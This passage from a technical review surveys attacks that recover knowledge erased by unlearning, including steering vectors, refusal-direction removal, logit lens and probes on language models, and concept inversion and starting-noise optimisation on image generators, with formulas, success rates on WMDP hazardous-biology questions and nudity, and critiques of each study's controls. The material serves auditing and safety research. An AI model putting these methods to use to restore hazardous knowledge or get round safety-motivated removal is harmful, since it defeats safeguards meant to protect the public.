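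Across six unlearning methods, emphasis recovered an average of 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% of those to WMDP biology questions. Repeated random sampling recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3% respectively. The results varied widely between unlearning methods. On the news articles, emphasis recovered 83.3% of the answers that one method had removed but only 9.5% of those that RMU had removed.

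The emphasised words all come from the question, and the original model only helps to choose them, so they can't spell out the answer. With five important words there are 31 possible subsets, and picking the one that works adds less than 5 bits of information. This still matters for multiple-choice questions, where a few changes of wording might produce the right letter by luck, but much less for names and events in a novel. So the Harry Potter result, though the lowest of the three averages, is probably the best evidence that the unlearned models had kept some of their knowledge.

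*POPS* (2026) extends prompt optimisation to models that handle both images and text. It reports a recovery rate of 82%, compared with 48% for a widely used word-level search called greedy coordinate gradient. However, the full attack also alters the model's weights, and the paper attributes about 70% of the recovery to the optimised prompt.

### Learning a new word for an erased image

Image generators also convert the words of a prompt into vectors, so an attacker can add a new word to the vocabulary and optimise its vector. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* calls this Concept Inversion. The method adapts textual inversion, a technique for teaching a generator a new object or style from a few pictures.

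For each erased object, the attack started from 30 pictures found through an image search. It added noise to a picture and had the unlearned generator predict that noise, using a prompt that contained the new word. It then adjusted the word's vector v to reduce

‖ε − ε_u(x, v)‖²

where ε is the noise it had added and x is the noisy picture. After 1,000 such steps, the attacker could write "a photo of a" followed by the new word and get new images of the object. The weights never changed.

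The paper tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table covers four of them and shows how often a classifier recognised the intended object. The averages cover ten object classes.

| Erasure method | Average after erasure | Average after the attack | Churches after the attack | Golf balls after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 0.2% | 60.1% | 87.4% | 28.6% |
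| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 2.9% | 59.4% | 82.2% | 18.6% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 72.6% | 28.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| None (original model) | 77.9% | – | 79.6% | 96.2% |

Safe Latent Diffusion is a useful comparison because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept is certainly still in the model. The attack fully recovered golf balls there, but recovered far fewer after the three methods that change the weights. Those methods may have destroyed part of the model's knowledge of golf balls, or made it unreachable through a single new word. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard attack failed against Safe Latent Diffusion and the researchers had to change the loss to counteract its guidance.

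The objection to soft prompts partly applies here too. A word vector in this generator has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. That is far too little to store 30 photographs, but it could easily hold a description of a church in terms of things the model can still generate, such as towers, stone walls and arched windows. Textual inversion is designed to describe objects that a model has no name for, so it might succeed even if the model retained nothing about churches.

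However, the vector's task is harder than that of a soft prompt that forces one fixed answer. It is more like a universal prompt, because it has to produce a recognisable object from hundreds of different samples of starting noise (which an attacker could also optimise). But every picture used for the fitting shows the erased object, so the test has no held-out facts. This is similar to the removal of every basketball player, where the examples reveal the answer for the remaining players.

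The paper includes a control for this objection. The researchers trained two small generators from scratch on handwritten digits, leaving every zero out of the training data for one. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the generator trained without zeros. They also tested the method on Stable Diffusion with four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in its training data, Gwen Stacy appeared rarely if at all, and Spider-Man 2099 came from a film released after the data was collected. The method worked significantly worse for the last two.

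Learned words therefore depend on what the model has seen, unlike the soft prompts that forced TOFU answers. The paper supports this with sample images rather than scores, and "worse" results could still be partly successful, so it gives no baseline to subtract from the 60.1% for ESD. Results for a simple shape such as a zero are also weak evidence of how well a generator could produce a church without having learned what one looks like.

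The learned words also produced the erased concept when the researchers transferred them to the original generator. The researchers take this as a sign that erasure only moves a concept to a different place among the word vectors. A vector that described a church by its parts would also explain the result, because the original model can generate towers and arched windows too.

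## Activation steering and reading hidden states

A soft prompt changes a model's input. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also change its hidden states by adding a vector to them, which is called activation steering. Or they can search the hidden states, without changing them, for answers that don't appear in the output.

### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless requests. As *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes it, the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, averages these states over each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

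v = mean h(first set) − mean h(second set)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets of prompts have in common, so v points from one kind of prompt towards the other. While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds α·v to the hidden state h at that layer, where α sets the strength. The researcher does not optimise v to produce a particular answer.

It isn't clear exactly why steering works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the hidden states used to build the vector, and the success rate changed substantially. The best vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the behaviour in question. A steering attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose a poor vector.

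### Steering towards the forgotten subject

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, built their vectors from the question and the unlearned model alone. They made anonymous versions of each question by replacing the names, places and fictitious creatures that pointed to the forgotten subject. For example, a question about Harry Potter's best friend might become the same question about someone called Daniel. For a question Q with N anonymous versions Q\*₁ to Q\*_N, the steering vector at layer l is

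S_l(Q) = A_l(Q) − (1/N) · Σ A_l(Q\*ₙ)

where A_l is the hidden state at that layer. All the versions ask for a best friend in the same words, so the difference is roughly what the name "Harry Potter" contributes. The attack adds a multiple of this vector back, but only while the model chooses the first token of its answer, which strongly influences the rest.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested the Who Is Harry Potter model on 62 questions that the original Llama-2 could easily answer, sampling 2,000 short answers to each. A real attacker wouldn't know which answers were right, so the researchers scored each answer by how common its most frequent word was across all the samples. They calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

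The original model had an AUC of 0.98, and the unlearned model had 0.75 without steering and 0.92 with it. Steering closed about three-quarters of the gap and often made the correct answer common enough for an attacker to pick it out. The AUC of 0.75 without steering also means that plain sampling already leaked a fair amount.

The attack failed on narrower facts. On 40 questions about two TOFU authors, steering almost never made the correct answers more frequent and sometimes made them rarer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tested steering after using the ROME method to replace a fact in a model with a false one. Steering made the false answer less likely but didn't bring back the true one. In two examples the true answer was among the 40 most likely tokens, but the researchers attribute this to the people's names, which hint at a nationality or mother tongue.

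Their explanation is that a model can get from Harry Potter to his best friend by many routes, including their school, their adventures and countless articles about the books. Unlearning cuts the links from the name, and steering restores them. But the model learned a TOFU author's birthplace from a single sentence, so steering towards the author has no other route to it. This is plausible, but the experiments on narrow facts also used a different unlearning method and models much smaller than Llama-2-7B. More importantly, a different steering vector does recover TOFU facts.

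### The same facts in five languages

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on various combinations of the five languages. They then trained the models to forget two of TOFU's 200 fictional authors, mainly by preference training towards "I don't know". Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the true one, and human annotators agreed with its judgements 89% of the time.

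Removing a fact in one language often left it available in others. The table shows the scores of a Qwen model that had learned about the authors in all five languages and then unlearned two of those authors in English only.

| Language of the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 7 |
| Chinese | 100 | 92 |
| German | 95 | 50 |
| Russian | 97 | 78 |
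| Turkish | 92 | 43 |

Anyone could recover most of these facts by asking in Chinese, which isn't very surprising, since this model had learned every fact five times. Models fine-tuned in a single language give better evidence of how the languages are connected. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors only in Turkish scored 11 on English questions about them, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Another model, fine-tuned in English, scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English. Both results suggest that a model often retrieves a fact whatever the language of the question, but has trouble expressing it in a language other than the one it learned it in.

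Xiang and colleagues gave the same questions to a model before and after unlearning and measured how closely the directions of its hidden states matched. The directions were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. Unlearning may therefore have left the retrieval of facts mostly intact and interfered with expressing them in words. The researchers warn that similar hidden states don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact.

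They also split the change in hidden state for each question i into two parts:

change for question i = g + εᵢ

Here g is a shift common to all the questions, and εᵢ is the shift specific to question i. If g suppresses the answers, subtracting it should bring them back. An attacker could estimate g without the forgotten facts by measuring the shift when a model unlearns something else.

### Reversing the shift with facts about other authors

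To do this, Xiang and colleagues picked some of the authors that the model was supposed to keep, and unlearned those from the original model. (The original here is the model after fine-tuning on TOFU.) They gave both models English questions about these other authors. At each layer they scaled the hidden states to length 1, subtracted the original's states from the unlearned model's, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them an estimate of g. They then asked the first unlearned model about the authors it had forgotten, and changed its hidden states as it answered:

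h ← h − α · ‖h‖ · g

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The same arithmetic is behind reversed guidance, which works on the output probabilities of two models instead of their hidden states.

As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and a question about another author gives (3, 4) in the original model and (5, 0) after unlearning. Scaled to length 1, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0.4, −0.8), which becomes g = (0.45, −0.89) at length 1. If a question about a forgotten author gives (10, 0) in the unlearned model, the attack with α = 0.5 moves this to about (7.8, 4.5). Using α = 0.89 instead gives (6, 8), which has the same direction as the original model's hidden state for the other author. The recovery is this accurate only if unlearning shifts the hidden states for both authors in the same way.

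Steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Vectors built from English questions also worked in the other four languages. Random vectors of the same length produced much smaller and less consistent gains. The table gives the best recovery scores from further tests, including two on models that had not been trained to refuse. For the Qwen test, the researchers built the vector from Chinese questions.

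| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, training towards "I don't know" | 68% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma, Negative Preference Optimization | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

These results are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and layers that worked best on the forgotten facts. An attacker who didn't know the answers would have to guess these settings or tune them on other data. The attack also needs the original model, so it is mainly useful for audits. The models had learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge from a model's main training may respond differently.

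Even so, this is much better evidence of residual knowledge than a soft prompt that may contain the whole answer. Building g used no questions or answers about the forgotten authors. The original model knew the answers, but only its hidden states for questions about other people went into g, and subtraction removed most of what was specific to those questions. The same vectors also had to work for 40 different questions.

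The tuning could supply only a little information. If the researchers had tried 10 strengths at each of 25 starting layers, choosing the best of the 250 settings would have added about 8 bits for the whole forget set. That might inflate the score somewhat, but it is too little to encode the biographies of two authors.

The researchers did not apply the same vector to a model fine-tuned on only the other 198 authors, which would have been a useful control. Steering may make a model more willing to guess, and some TOFU answers are easy to guess from an author's name or birthplace. Guessing is unlikely to account for a 90% recovery, but it might account for part of the 50%.

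### Is unlearning just a refusal?

If one shift hides many facts, the unlearned model might simply be refusing to discuss them. Refusals in chat models depend heavily on one direction in the hidden states, which researchers find by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. To remove a direction g of length 1 altogether, they replace each hidden state h with

h − (h · g) · g

where h · g measures how far h points along g. If unlearning relied on ordinary refusal, removing the refusal direction would bring the knowledge back.

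Tests on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, each made with a different method, give little support to the idea that removing a refusal direction recovers unlearned knowledge. Only one version, made with a variant of representation misdirection (RMU), had a direction that cleanly controlled its refusals. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not measurably improve accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 percentage points. The version trained to say "I don't know" already refused no harmful requests, so it had no ordinary refusals to remove. The other four had no clean refusal direction or were too badly damaged to test.

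Removing the average shift between the original and unlearned models worked better. It restored 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 61% for the variant, but only 19% for the "I don't know" version. These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge came back. In a sample of answers that changed after the attack on the two RMU models, only 40% to 47% included reasoning that supported the correct choice.

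Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, report an even stronger recovery. They used a relative of RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The method adds a chosen vector to the hidden states of forget text. They made four versions of the model, three with vectors for refusal, truthfulness and positive sentiment, and one with a random vector. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9% to between 26% and 30%. Removing the resulting shift in the hidden states brought all four versions back to at least 62.5%. The choice of vector made almost no difference, and the refusal vector hid the knowledge no better than the random one.

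The shift also carried over between subjects. Dang and colleagues estimated it from cybersecurity material, and removing it restored biology accuracy to between 62.1% and 64.1%. This resembles the test with other TOFU authors, although here the model had unlearned both subjects together. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* offers a possible explanation. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, in which words from the forget set become triggers that disturb the hidden states wherever they appear. If many triggers cause a similar disturbance, removing it once would make all the knowledge it suppresses accessible again.

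### The logit lens

A language model's final step multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix W, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state h at an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h)

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The highest score gives the word that the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The method needs no training and no answers, so a forgotten fact that shows up in the middle layers must come from the model, unless it was easy to guess. The readings are noisy in early layers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because the hidden states there are still far from the form that W expects.

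Developers also use the lens to decide where to unlearn. *TULIP* (2026) uses it to estimate the layer at which each forgotten answer takes shape, then trains only the layers up to that point. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it helps to avoid the last layers. It tried unlearning at different depths and used the lens to measure the probability of the correct answers inside the model. Unlearning at layer 30 barely changed this probability in English (29.39% before, 29.42% after), and the facts still appeared in the model's output. Unlearning at layer 2 lowered the probability but also damaged facts the model was meant to keep, for which the probability in Hindi fell from 30.05% to 3.47%. A low reading can therefore result from general damage to the model rather than removal of the intended facts.

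A low score from the lens can also mean the knowledge is present in a form the lens can't read. Dang and colleagues applied the lens to their four versions of Zephyr-7B, and at the last layer it scored between 25.8% and 28.0% on the biology questions, no better than asking the models directly. Earlier layers didn't help. Yet the same models recovered almost completely once the researchers removed the shift. The unlearning had moved the hidden states away from where W could turn them into the right words. With a different unlearning method, which removes a component from the hidden states instead of adding one, the lens did find some of the knowledge in the middle layers.

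If the logit lens finds a correct answer in the middle layers, the model probably still holds the fact. Failing to find one is very weak evidence that the fact is gone, especially in models unlearned with RMU or similar methods.

### Probes and what they can learn for themselves

A probe is a small model that someone trains to extract information from the hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

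p = softmax(W·h + b)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and training sets W and b so that the correct answer gets a high one. Because a probe learns its own W, it can read hidden states that have moved away from the model's vocabulary. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on hidden states was a probe of this kind.

A probe can also learn the answers from its training labels instead of reading them from the model's hidden states. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples. The WMDP biology test has only 1,273 questions, so a probe could get every training question right even if the model had no knowledge of the answers. Soft prompts fitted to complete answers have the same problem.

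Here too, the auditor should test the probe on held-out facts and compare the result with a baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy means little without such a baseline. It also reports that four existing unlearning methods changed a model's output but left an internal signature of memorised text in place.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) probed the hidden states at a chosen layer with a decoder that writes out full answers. It trained the decoder on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books), it found that unlearning had mostly left the information in the hidden states and made the model's output layers insensitive to it. The paper also argues that multiple-choice probes are too weak, because a decoder can recover full answers from a model that fails every multiple-choice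 question.

However, a decoder that can write sentences can also make educated guesses. If it is trained on some of the questions about a TOFU author, it could infer the answers to others, for example by using the author's city of birth to guess what language they write in. Holding out whole authors would make this harder. The best baseline would be the same decoder trained on the hidden states of a retrained reference model.

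### Scattered and aligned activations

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of whether a model knows a subject that needs no trained probe, no answers and no original model. It uses the same vector that Seyitoğlu and colleagues used for steering, the hidden state for a question minus the hidden state for its anonymous version. Instead of adding this vector back, Peleg and colleagues compute one for each of many questions about the subject and check whether the vectors point the same way. They hypothesize that the vectors line up when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't, which they call fragmentation.

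One version of the measure sorts the questions into ten batches, takes the average direction of each batch, and averages the squared distance between pairs of these directions. For two directions a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 · cos(a, b)

which is 0 if they are the same and 2 if they are at right angles. Other versions use an entropy that reflects how many independent directions the vectors occupy.

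Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU authors in ten models not trained on TOFU. The TOFU vectors were more scattered in every model, by an average of 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2. For each measure and model, they used the layer with the clearest separation, but a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the network worked about as well.

The separation is impressive, but knowledge may not be its only cause. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors. Removing the names of unrelated people might scatter the vectors even if the model knew all those people well. Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars, but that is also a single fictional world, and they used the same TOFU questions. A test with several real authors, or with one invented world,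 would distinguish between the two explanations.

They then asked whether fragmentation predicts how easily an attack recovers unlearned knowledge. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), and ran four attacks on the resulting models. The table shows the rank correlation between fragmentation and the success of each attack, using one of the measures that reached statistical significance.

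| Attack | Measure of fragmentation | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Putting examples in the prompt | Distance between batch directions | −0.51 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, a word-level prompt search | Entropy of the plain hidden states | +0.45 |
| Steering with anonymous questions | Entropy of the differences | +0.48 |
| Membership inference, which guesses whether a text was in the training data | None | Not significant |

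More fragmentation went with less recovery from examples in the prompt but more recovery from the prompt search and from steering, so a developer can't treat high or low fragmentation as safe in general. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples work through one coherent direction, while the other two attacks benefit from having many directions to exploit, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this.

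The correlations are also modest. A rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. When the researchers limited the analysis to models that met their criteria for successful unlearning, only the result for examples in the prompt remained significant. Even that result is hard to use, because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any of the models.

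Peleg and colleagues propose fragmentation as a screening test that takes little compute, and say that if unlearning leaves it unchanged, that is a strong sign that attacks will succeed. Their results for gradient ascent count against this. Gradient ascent left fragmentation in Llama-3-8B almost unchanged, yet it was the only unlearning method that consistently reduced the steering attack to near chance in all three models. It may have damaged the models too badly for them to express what they knew. In that case, fragmentation could correctly indicate that the knowledge remained but fail to predict whether the attack would work.

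## Searching for the starting noise in image models

Image generators start each picture from random noise, an input that language models lack. The software normally generates new noise for every picture, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can choose it. Researchers have found starting noise that makes generators produce churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's brushwork after unlearning them, sometimes without any prompt. These results are hard to interpret because the noise may already contain the picture.

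### Running a generator backwards

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Some samplers (the procedures that turn noise predictions into an image) add fresh randomness at each step. Others, such as DDIM, add none, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Write xₜ for the partly denoised image with t steps left, and aₜ for a number that rises from nearly 0 in pure noise to 1 in the finished image. A DDIM step uses the predicted noise ε(xₜ) to estimate the finished image,

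x̂₀ = [xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε(xₜ)] / √aₜ

and then puts back slightly less noise than there was before:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε(xₜ)

Solving for xₜ gives the step in reverse,

xₜ = C₁ · xₜ₋₁ + C₂ · ε(xₜ)

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on the values of aₜ. Repeating this from a finished picture leads back to the noise that would produce it. This is diffusion inversion, which the MemoRa attack runs partway to make variations on a few pictures.

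The reversed formula needs the network's prediction for xₜ, but xₜ is the unknown, so ordinary inversion uses the prediction for xₜ₋₁ instead. In an invented example with single numbers, let C₁ = 0.9, C₂ = 0.5 and xₜ₋₁ = 2, and suppose the network always predicts 0.4 times its input. Ordinary inversion gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2, but the correct answer is 2.25. Denoising from 2.2 gives about 1.96 instead of 2, and such errors add up over 50 steps.

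If the steps were infinitely small, the process would be exactly reversible for almost any smooth network, trained or not, so every picture would have its own starting noise. The noise has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can encode the whole picture. Finding noise that reproduces a church therefore doesn't by itself show that the weights still hold anything about churches.

### Is the noise ordinary?

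Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tried to deal with this by also checking how likely the noise is. They argued that a model has forgotten a concept if no likely noise produces a good picture of it. They inverted pictures of six erased concepts through models treated with nine removal methods, using a more accurate form of inversion with each picture's caption as the prompt. They then ran each unlearned model forwards from the noise they found.

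Ordinary starting noise consists of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution. For noise x, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(x) = ½ · 16,384 · log(2π) + ½ · ‖x‖² ≈ 15,056 + ½ · ‖x‖²

It averages about 23,248 for real draws, with a standard deviation of about 90. In one example, the noise for a church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below average.

The formula depends only on ‖x‖, the length of the noise vector, which is about 128 for real draws. Any pattern scaled to that length gets the same score as ordinary noise, even a compressed picture of the church. The check can therefore reject noise of the wrong length but can't detect a picture hidden in it.

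The researchers found the raw likelihoods hard to interpret, so they compared pictures of the erased concept with ordinary photographs. For each set, they measured how far the distribution of likelihoods was from that of real noise, then divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the photographs. A high ratio would suggest that the model had made the concept unusually unlikely. The table compares Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) with the original model and gives the match between a picture and its reconstruction in decibels, where higher is better.

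| Concept | Match after ESD | Match in the original | Ratio after ESD | Ratio in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.76 | 28.71 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.47 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 | 28.97 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 27.27 | 27.61 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

The two models are almost indistinguishable. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concepts persist, but a test that did not depend on the model's knowledge of churches would give the same result. They did not run their test on a model trained without the concept.

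The ratio can also hide a serious failure. After EraseDiff removed nudity, the noise for nude pictures was over five times as far from real noise as in the original model, and the noise for ordinary photographs was nearly fourteen times as far. The ratio of the two distances was 0.54, which looks as if the model remembers nudity very well but probably reflects the general damage EraseDiff does to the generator.

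The researchers' own test with a scrambled picture is more informative. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result. The match fell to 15 decibels, and the noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average. Inversion therefore works worse on images unlike anything in the training data. But for a model that had learned about other buildings, a church would be much less unusual than shuffled patches.

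They also found at least ten quite different noise vectors for each of several erased pictures, and suggest that this makes complete erasure even harder. To find the vectors, they started from unrelated photographs and optimised different compressed images until the decoder turned each one into nearly the same church. Much of the variety therefore comes from the decoder. The original model again gave similar results.

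### Inversion with an empty prompt

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the prompt. Most removal methods change what a model does with the name of a concept, so an attack that relies on the name has to overcome that change. An empty prompt gives the unlearned model no guidance to reverse. The earlier algebra for ESD assumed that ESD's training leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, and TINA uses that prediction.

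Plain inversion with an empty prompt recovers the rough layout of a picture but blurs its details. TINA therefore corrects each step before taking the next. It starts with the ordinary estimate of xₜ and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

‖C₁ · xₜ₋₁ + C₂ · ε(xₜ) − xₜ‖²

In the example with single numbers, this moves the estimate from 2.2 to 2.25. TINA makes 25 such adjustments at each of 50 steps, then runs the same unlearned model forwards from the resulting noise, still with an empty prompt.

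On pictures of tench after ESD, the full method succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers made too few adjustments and 30% for ordinary text-guided inversion. They attribute the 30% to the model's resistance to the prompt. However, Rusanovsky and colleagues also guided their inversion with captions, and a classifier recognised 78% of their reconstructed tench after ESD, so the accuracy of the inversion may matter more than the absence of a prompt.

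TINA also succeeded on 72% of tench pictures after unlearning with STEREO, which trains models to withstand adversarial prompts, compared with 2% for an optimised prompt. Xiang and colleagues took such results as proof that current methods only hide concepts, but their follow-up paper undermines that conclusion.

### Reconstructing a picture with an untrained network

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about images. A classifier checked whether the reconstructions showed the style or person in the target picture. The table gives the success rates for 50 pictures of each.

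| Attack on the random network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a better starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

This control seriously undermines the results of the original version. TINA had recovered Van Gogh's style in 70% of cases after ESD and 44% after STEREO, but the untrained network scored 60%. The STEREO result is therefore lower than what the attack can achieve without any knowledge of Van Gogh.

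An idealised network that always predicts zero noise shows how this could happen. Each inversion step just multiplies the picture by C₁, which is less than 1. After 50 steps the "starting noise" is a very faint copy of the picture, and running the sampler forwards makes it bright again. Real random networks don't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues saw the same thing happen, with the numbers shrinking during inversion when they should have grown.

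TINA+ penalises this shrinkage. If someone adds real noise to a compressed picture x₀, the expected squared length at step t is

mₜ = aₜ · ‖x₀‖² + (1 − aₜ) · 16,384

The attack measures how many standard deviations the actual squared length is from mₜ:

rₜ = (‖xₜ‖² − mₜ) / standard deviation

It then adds the penalty

max(0, −rₜ − 10)²

to the error that TINA already minimises. There is no penalty unless the squared length is more than ten standard deviations too small. For pure noise, where the expected value is 16,384 and the standard deviation about 181, this limit is roughly 14,570. TINA+ also replaces the first tenth of the inversion with real random noise added to the picture, because the step-by-step calculation is fragile when there is almost no noise. This is the better starting point in the table, and it wasn't enough without the penalty.

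With these changes, the attack still worked on unlearned models. The next table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under this attack and under UnlearnDiffAtk, a strong attack that optimises a few extra words in the prompt.

| Removal method | Church, prompt attack | Church, TINA+ | Van Gogh, prompt attack | Van Gogh, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66% | 90% | 32% | 60% |
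| FMN | 98% | 92% | 56% | 70% |
| SPM | 94% | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 92% | 2% | 68% |
| STEREO | 10% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| SalUn | 68% | 90% | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 50% | 94% | – | – |
| SH | 4% | 90% | – | – |
| Ablating Concepts | – | – | 77% | 72% |
| MACE | – | – | 56% | 72% |
| RECE | – | – | 64% | 72% |

The attack also recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 cases from an ESD-erased version of PixArt, a transformer-based generator. After ESD erased Van Gogh's style, the learned words from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* recovered it only 8% of the time, partly because they tended to produce portraits of the painter instead of pictures in his style.

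These results are much stronger than TINA's, since the same procedure fails completely on the random network. But a random network can't draw anything, whereas a reference model retrained without churches could still draw walls, towers and sky. TINA+ shows that success requires a trained generator, but not that the generator must have been trained on churches, because Xiang and colleagues did not test one trained without them.

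TINA+'s church results give some reason to worry about this, because they are nearly the same for every removal method, including SH, which badly damages the generator. MemoRa, which has to produce new churches from a prompt, recovered few of them after SH or AdvUnlearn. TINA+ scored 90% and 92% against these two methods, but it only had to reproduce a church picture it had been given, so its evidence includes no equivalent of a test on held-out facts.

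The results for STEREO suggest that the score depends partly on what the removal did to the model. When TINA failed on STEREO, the images kept the painting's composition but lost its brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues think STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the model's representation of the style itself.

### Starting noise for new pictures

An attack that reproduces a picture the attacker already has is useful only as an audit. Initial Latent Variable Optimization (IVO), which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Illusion of Forgetting*, produces new pictures that follow a prompt. It takes a reference picture of the concept from the internet, inverts it to get a promising start, and then optimises the noise x to minimise

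‖ε_o(z, c) − ε_u(x, c)‖² + ‖ε_o(ẑ, ∅) − ε_u(x, ∅)‖²

Here ε_o and ε_u are the predictions of the original and unlearned models, z is the noise given to the original, and ẑ is the noise from the reference picture. The first term brings the unlearned model's response to the prompt c closer to the original's, and the second keeps the noise close in meaning to the reference. To save computation, IVO calculates both terms at just one of the 50 denoising steps. It also stores successful noise and reuses it with other prompts.

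IVO recovered parachutes in an average of 87.7% of attempts across six removal methods, compared with 49.0% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It recovered Van Gogh's style in an average of 91.8% of attempts across eight methods, while no prompt attack averaged more than 17.3%. IVO clearly failed only against SalUn's removal of nudity, where it succeeded 16% of the time. Its advantage over prompt attacks depends on the set-up, though. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered parachutes after ESD in 12% of the attempts by Li and colleagues, but in 58% of those by Xiang and colleagues.

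The reference picture helps but isn't essential. In a test on nudity, IVO succeeded 84% of the time when it started from noise made from a nude picture, 68% from random noise and 62% from noise made from a harmless picture. Starting from random noise also took more than twice as many optimisation steps as starting from the nude picture's noise. The original model isn't essential either, since replacing it with an unlearned model still gave success rates between 84% and 100%. *The Illusion of Forgetting* leaves testing an attack without both to future work. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) extends IVO's formulation to flow-matching generators, the family that includes FLUX.

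Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves knowledge intact and breaks only the links from words to that knowledge. Part of their argument is that unlearned models still sometimes draw the erased concept from an ordinary prompt, which they say would be impossible if the knowledge were gone. This shows that some of the knowledge remains, but not that all of it does. The optimised noise could also supply part of the missing knowledge, because its 16,384 numbers are fitted to another model's predictions. Testing the method on a random network or a model retrained without the concept would show how much the noise supplies.

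### Ordinary random seeds

An attacker may not need to optimise the noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) drew new noise for the same prompts. Software generates its random noise from a number called a seed, and standard benchmarks often fix one seed per prompt. The researchers took 200 prompts for nudity and, for each, made one image with the benchmark's seed and 20 with other seeds. They counted how often nudity appeared with the other seeds, using only the prompts that had seemed safe with the benchmark's seed.

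| Model | Images with nudity, benchmark seed | Images with nudity, 20 other seeds | Prompts that had seemed safe, 20 other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

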